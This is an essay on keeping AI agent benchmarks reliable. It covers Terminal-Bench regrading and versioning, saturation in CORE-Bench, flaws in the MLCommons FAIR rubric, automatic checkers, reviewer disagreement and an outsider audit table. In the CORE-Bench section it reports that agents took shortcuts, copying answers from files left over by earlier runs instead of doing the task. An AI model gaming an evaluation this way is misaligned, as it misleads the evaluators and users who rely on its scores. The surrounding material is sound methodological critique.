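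Regrading an old entry requires its saved outputs. According to Terminal-Bench's announcement of version 3.0, the software now copies the files an agent produced out of its container and tests them in a separate one, so the files remain available after the model is withdrawn. If the maintainers had stored such files for version 2.0, they could have regraded every old entry, including those from withdrawn models, on the two corrected tasks that ask an agent to write one program that works in two languages (polyglot-c-py and polyglot-rust-c). Average pass rates on those tasks rose by 75 and 62 points after a change to the tests alone.

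If an old entry needs a new run but its model is no longer available, the entry should stay on the old version's leaderboard, labelled with its version and date. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboards*, Terminal-Bench keeps a separate ranking for each version and requires entrants to use the matching dataset. Converting old scores with a fitted line is unreliable. The line above, for example, would have put Claude Code with Opus 4.6 more than 7 points too low.

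Leaderboards that grow over time also need a rule for choosing among repeated measurements. Sarkar had tested some models more than once and compared two reasonable rules, one that preferred the larger series and one that preferred the earliest. The choice changed the figures for four of the eight models and moved three of them in the ranking. Sarkar had originally applied one of these rules without recording it. Organisers can avoid this by stating the rule beside the table and keeping every run.

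Buchanan and colleagues recommend that each release be a numbered dataset with a checksum for every task and a public list of changes. Terminal-Bench users can already include the full version number in the command they run, so a paper that prints the command also shows which version was used.

### What a saturated benchmark is still good for

Even a repaired benchmark can stop separating the best models as they improve. By September 2026, the top five of the 22 entries on Harbor's leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1 scored between 85.8% and 87.4%, each with a margin of error of more than a point. The version 3.0 tasks separated strong models better. Two models that were 4.9 points apart on 2.1 were 12.7 points apart on 3.0. However, a harder replacement is expensive, and the old tasks may still contain some of the lost information about how models differ.

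Pass-or-fail grading is one reason a benchmark can stop separating the best models. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored published runs from eight benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the ten best agents have different contest scores but tie when graded only on whether they beat the median human. In a new run of some Terminal-Bench tasks, models with identical pass rates differed more than tenfold on a quantity that the tests measure and then discard, such as how fast a program runs. Graded scores would separate these models without adding tasks, but they suit only tasks that produce a number.

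CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published research. After agents reached near-perfect scores on its hardest level, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) read the agents' logs for *Life After Benchmark Saturation* and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. In a typical shortcut, a file left over from an earlier run already contained the answer, so the agent could copy it without running anything. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these faults. Nadgir and colleagues corrected or removed the affected tasks and added ten, making a 39-task set called CORE-Bench v1.1. Under Terminal-Bench's rules it would be version 2.0, because the tasks differ.

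The corrected version is saturated too. One agent solved all 39 tasks, and the next best missed one. Yet the runs still showed differences that matter to someone choosing an agent:

- **Cost.** GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort both scored 97.4%, but the first cost about 60% less.
- **Scaffold.** The best scaffold still depended on the model. GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 94.9% of the tasks in Codex and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, where Opus 4.6 solved them all.
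- **Self-knowledge.** In repeated runs, five agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32.1%, and their confidence did not predict which tasks they had got wrong.

Accuracy can also hide which tasks an agent fails. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some failures again came from the time limit. In one case, an agent had computed the correct value but reached the 45-minute limit before it could submit its answer.

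Nadgir and colleagues ran a separate study to learn whether such agents help people, since CORE-Bench scores, saturated or not, cannot show how much time an agent saves its user. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers in 50 sessions, half of them with an agent. The work took 2.11 times as long without an agent, and five of the 25 sessions without one hit the three-hour limit. The study is seriously limited because the participants were co-authors who knew when they had an agent, and because it measured time but not whether the reproduced results were right.

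## Judging whether a benchmark is FAIR

The Terminal-Bench and CORE-Bench teams found faults by running their own benchmarks and reading agents' logs. Someone who only wants to choose a benchmark or decide whether to trust a score needs a quicker method, and several groups have developed rubrics and automatic checkers for this. The science working group of MLCommons, the consortium that maintains Croissant, has a rubric that covers a whole benchmark. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (Hawks, von Laszewski et al., November 2025) describes the rubric and lists ratings for about 70 tasks, from classifying particle jets to forecasting earthquakes.

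### The MLCommons rubric

Raters give a benchmark up to five points in each of six categories.

| Category | What earns the five points |
|---|---|
| Software environment | Baseline code that is available, complete, well documented and runs unchanged; a container or set-up instructions |
| Problem specification | A clear task; a stated data format, inputs and outputs; system constraints, such as a limit on response time |
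| Dataset | One point for each FAIR letter, and one for well-defined splits |
| Performance metrics | Up to three points for clear definitions, and up to two for how well the metrics capture a solution's performance |
| Reference solution | A public, documented solution with an open model, a list of requirements and results on every metric |
| Documentation | Explanations of the task, background, motivation and evaluation criteria; an academic paper |

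The rating is the average of the six scores, and MLCommons endorses a benchmark that reaches 4.5. That average requires 27 of the 30 possible points, so a benchmark can lose any three points and still qualify.

All three lost points can come from the dataset. Suppose a benchmark earns full marks in the other five categories. Its data have proper splits and use a standard, documented format, but they have no persistent identifier or licence, and users must email one of the researchers to get them. The dataset earns one point for the splits and one for interoperability, so the average is (25 + 2) / 6 = 4.5. MLCommons would endorse this benchmark even though its dataset meets only one of the four FAIR principles and the same paper defines a benchmark's dataset as one that adheres to them. A minimum score for each category would remove this contradiction.

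The dataset points are also coarse. Findability alone covers four sub-principles, and the rubric does not specify how many of them a dataset must meet to earn its point. Some published averages, such as 4.42 and 3.75, are possible only if raters gave half points, and the criteria have no rule for those.

The rubric applies the FAIR criteria only to data. Its software points partly overlap with them, but a benchmark gets no points for licensing its scoring code, giving each release an identifier, publishing item-level results or protecting its test data from contamination. A rater who equates "accessible" with "open" might also deny the accessibility point to a benchmark with a hidden test set.

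### The ratings of two HDR tasks

Eighteen of the listed tasks reached the threshold, seven of them with a score of exactly 4.5. Two tasks from the HDR anomaly-detection challenge scored below it. The gravitational-wave task received 4.17 (25 of 30 points), and the sea-level task received 3.83 (23 points). MMLU also received 3.83.

Hawks and colleagues print only the averages and refer readers to the online catalogue for the category scores. An early version of the catalogue's report, by MLCommons, has scores and comments for both tasks on an older ten-point scale:

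| Category | Gravitational waves | Sea level |
|---|---|---|
| Problem specification | 9 | 9 |
| Dataset | 10 | 9 |
| Metrics | 9 | 9 |
| Reference solution | 1 | 1 |
| Documentation | 9 | 6.5 |
| Software | Not yet rated | Not yet rated |

These scores cannot be converted into the final ones, because the working group later changed the scale and rated the software. But they suggest that both tasks lost most of their points on the reference solution, and the sea-level task ranked lower mainly because of its documentation. On the final scale, a zero for the reference solution and full marks elsewhere would give exactly 4.17, but so would many other combinations.

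The low score for the reference solution is hard to justify. The rater commented on both tasks that no starter model or baseline code was linked. But A3D3 (2024), the institute behind the gravitational-wave task, directed participants in its slides to starter kits for all three tasks and to example submissions. The winners of the gravitational-wave task ran the organisers' sample program before building their own model, and the catalogue's notes on that task also mention a starter kit. Perhaps the rater meant only that the catalogue entry had no link to one.

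The score of nine out of ten for metrics is also doubtful, because the raters' description of the metrics did not match the challenge. The organisers specified the false positive rate at one fixed threshold, and used average rates and the F1 score for the sea-level task. The raters instead praised both tasks for using precision, recall and ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model's scores separate two classes across all thresholds. The November paper repeats the raters' description.

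In the early report, these scores also appear under the wrong headings. The comments about gravitational waves are in the sea-level entry, and the comments about sea level are in the entry for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A program that looked up the gravitational-wave task would find a score of 9 for its reference solution, with a comment about using language models for forecasting. A program that checked only the file's structure would miss these errors, because every field has a valid name and a valid number. The table above assigns each score to the task that its comment describes.

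The way the team built the catalogue may explain some of these errors. According to *Ranking and Classifying AI Benchmarks*, a poster by Shiraishi and Hawks from the physics laboratory Fermilab, the team compiled the first 23 entries with AI tools and checked each one by hand. It added the ratings later. Some summaries in the report still contain a chatbot's citation markers.

The ratings are best read as informed opinions, and *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025) describes them as "perceived". The working group also rated its own benchmarks, and all four of its tasks in the list scored 5.00. Gregor von Laszewski and Geoffrey Fox, who helped create those tasks, also co-wrote the rubric. The scores may well be deserved, since people who write the criteria know how to meet them, but a rating from outside the group would be more convincing.

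The catalogue itself would not do well on findability. The home page of *MLCommons Science Working Group AI Benchmarks Collection* (von Laszewski, Hawks and colleagues, 2025) gives a suggested citation for the report with a web address and a date, June 2025, but no DOI or version number. Since the rating scale changed after that date, two papers with the same citation may refer to different scores.

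### Automatic checkers

A program can avoid some human mistakes, since it applies the same test to every dataset. *Making Machine Learning Datasets and Models FAIR for HPC* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2022) compared automatic and manual assessment on machine-learning data from high-performance computing. The automatic tool, F-UJI, retrieves a dataset's public record and runs 17 tests on it. The manual tool was a Research Data Alliance questionnaire in which a person rates 41 indicators on a scale from "not applicable" to "fully implemented".

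Neither the questionnaire nor F-UJI was adequate alone. The questionnaire covers the principles in more detail and can be applied to individual data elements, but it is tedious and depends on the judgement of whoever fills it in. F-UJI is fast and consistent but has little support for many of the principles on metadata. Lin and colleagues also found that automatic services check only the description and format of the dataset as a whole, not its contents. F-UJI and a similar tool, FAIR-Checker, use different numbers of tests for the licence, so a dataset's score depends partly on the choice of tool.

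This limitation matters more for a benchmark than for ordinary research data. The faults that spoil a benchmark are usually inside the files, such as a wrong answer or a patient whose data appear in both the training and test sets. Faults may also be in the scoring code, which a dataset checker does not examine.

Lin and colleagues combined the two tools into a list of 47 indicators, using F-UJI's result wherever the tools overlapped. They applied it to a training dataset from XPlacer, an earlier project on memory optimisation. The dataset met 9 of the 47 indicators (19.1%) at first, and 39 (83.0%) after they worked through the reported problems.

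The improvement is large, and they could see what to fix from the list of failed indicators. The percentage is less informative, because eight of the 47 indicators concern findability and a dataset that failed only those eight would also score 83.0%. In practice it would probably fail a few more, since some accessibility indicators require a working identifier. As with the MLCommons average, strength in one area can hide a complete failure in another.

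Newer tools have partly removed this limitation. Croissant files, the Croissant Tasks validator and the Evaluation Cards website allow automatic checks of a dataset's records, the task description and published results, but these checks detect only missing or malformed information. For example, a Croissant Tasks file that wrongly named ROC-AUC as the metric of the gravitational-wave task would pass validation.

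AI agents can do more because they can run the code and read the tests. But in the audit of Terminal-Bench, they missed some faults and raised false alarms, so a person still had to read every report.

### Why trained reviewers disagree

Human reviewers can judge content, but they need to agree on what the criteria mean. Bhardwaj, Gujral and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Machine Learning Data Practices through a Data Curation Lens* by writing a rubric and applying it to 25 datasets from the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track. The rubric was based on data curation, the discipline of looking after data for future use. Four of its 19 dimensions were the FAIR principles, and others included ethics, representativeness and reliability. For each dimension, reviewers decided whether a dataset's documentation met a minimum standard and then how far it met a higher one.

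The reviewers disagreed on 32% of ratings in the training round, 25% in the first full round, 23% in the second and 7% in the third. Bhardwaj and colleagues improved the instructions after each round, but the reviewers also gained practice, so it is unclear how much each contributed. In the final evaluations, the reviewers also re-examined their ratings and settled disagreements, which may explain part of the drop. A newcomer with only the written rubric would probably agree with others less often.

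Bhardwaj and colleagues trace the disagreements to four difficulties, one of which is that some terms mean different things in the two fields. To a software engineer, "reliability" suggests that a dataset will stay available and work consistently, whereas to an archivist it means that the data truthfully represent the facts they record. One reviewer gave a dataset full marks for reliability because it had a DOI and a maintenance plan, neither of which an archivist would count as evidence of reliability.

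Open-ended criteria caused more disagreement. A standard statement about possible negative impacts satisfied some reviewers on ethics but not others. It was also unclear how much a dataset's creators should have to document, especially when they had built it from other people's data.

The remaining difficulty, deciding how deeply to examine a dataset, affects how reviewers judge interoperability, the I in FAIR. Three reviewers assessed a dataset stored as CSV, a plain-text table format. Two failed it because its documentation did not discuss how the data would work with other tools. The third gave it full marks because all the relevant information was on GitHub. The study's reference answer was a pass at the minimum level, since CSV is a standard format, and no credit at the higher level, since the data used no shared vocabularies. Even the minimum pass may be too generous, because nobody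 can use a CSV file without knowing what each column means.

The MLCommons rubric gives one point for interoperability without defining it further. If a benchmark has 27 points and a second rater withholds that point, its average falls from 4.5 to 4.33 and it loses the endorsement. Hawks and colleagues describe review by the working group but don't report how often two raters agree. Until someone measures this, a difference of one or two points between benchmarks means little.

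### An audit that an outsider can run

Questions such as "Is the dataset interoperable?" can lead to this kind of disagreement. An auditor can avoid much of it by replacing each question with an action that either works or fails. The table below gives one such test for each FAIR letter and each main part of an evaluation.

| Part | Findable | Accessible | Interoperable | Reusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
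| Dataset | Follow the identifier in the paper to the exact version used | Download the data or, if they are hidden, submit a dummy model under the published conditions | Load the data or the public sample with a standard tool, using only the metadata file | Compare the licence in the repository, on the website and in the paper |
| Code | Find the exact release that produced a published score | Download that release without asking anyone | Score a file of answers written by your own program | Install the code on a clean machine and reproduce the example's expected output |
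| Task description | Reach it from the dataset's record | Read the full prompt and rules without opening the code | Run the format's validator on the task file | Score a few invented answers by hand, then compare the result with the scoring code's |
| Results | Search for a model's score and find a record with its own identifier | Download the answer to each item, or find the stated reason for withholding them | Match every answer to its test item with a program | Recompute the published average from the answers |

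Most of these tests take minutes. Installing the code takes the longest, and can take hours.

An auditor can best test the task description by scoring invented answers by hand, choosing answers that would get different scores under different readings of the description. For MMLU, these could be answers in two subjects of different sizes, with one answer written as a full sentence. The auditor has found a fault if the description leaves the expected score unclear or the code returns a different score. For the HDR challenge, this test would have shown that "false positive rate" can be read in two ways.

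The auditor should publish all 16 outcomes, with the date and evidence for each, rather than a total score. Researchers need different parts of a benchmark to train a new model than to check an old score, and a total would not show which parts are missing. There is rarely a good reason to omit a licence, but some failures are deliberate. For example, outsiders cannot recompute the final HDR scores because the organisers withhold the test data, and the report should give that reason beside the failed test.

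### Whether a FAIR benchmark measures what it claims

A benchmark could pass all 16 tests and still be worthless as a measurement. Benitez Pereira, Escudero and Herranz Arribas (2026) argue in *I-CARE*, a method for studying how image generators forget concepts, that FAIR governs the form of an evaluation's materials but not their meaning. FAIR therefore cannot show that a score reflects the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

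In the Common Task Framework, the traditional arrangement for a challenge, competitors receive the same public training data, and a referee scores their entries on data they have not seen. This makes the scores comparable, while FAIR practice allows other researchers to reuse the data, models and scores. But if the test is a poor sample of the skill, the scores are misleading even when they are comparable and reusable.

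Suppose a test of medical reasoning consists of multiple-choice questions with four options, and the correct option is the longest one in 80% of them. The data have a DOI, a clear licence and a valid Croissant file, and the scoring code runs anywhere. A program that always picks the longest option would score 80% without any medical knowledge, and the metadata would not show this.

FAIR practice does let other people discover such faults. Anyone who can download the questions and run the scoring code can try the longest-option program in an afternoon. Researchers found the defective tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the effect of animal names on a deduction test because they could examine the tests or the individual answers.

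FAIR practice also contributes to validity in one respect. It calls for provenance records, which let outsiders judge whether a test's sample suits their purpose, though the records don't make the sample suitable.

However, public access to a test does not ensure that anyone examines it. SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit, and developers reported scores on it throughout that time. Publishing a test also makes contamination more likely, which itself threatens validity, but if the test is hidden, the public cannot examine it.

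People may also mistake a good FAIR rating for evidence of validity. The MLCommons endorsement, which identifies "high quality" benchmarks, could be misread this way. Only two of its 30 points concern how well the metrics capture performance, and a benchmark that earned neither could still average 4.67 and receive the endorsement. No points depend on whether the task represents the wider skill in question.

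Assessors should therefore report validity separately, starting with the claim the benchmark's scores are supposed to support. If the claim is that a model can recognise hybrid butterflies, DNA-based labels are good evidence that the answers are right, but they do not show that the model would work on photographs from another collection. If the claim is that an agent will save researchers time, the evidence must come from a study of people at work, like the one by Nadgir and colleagues.
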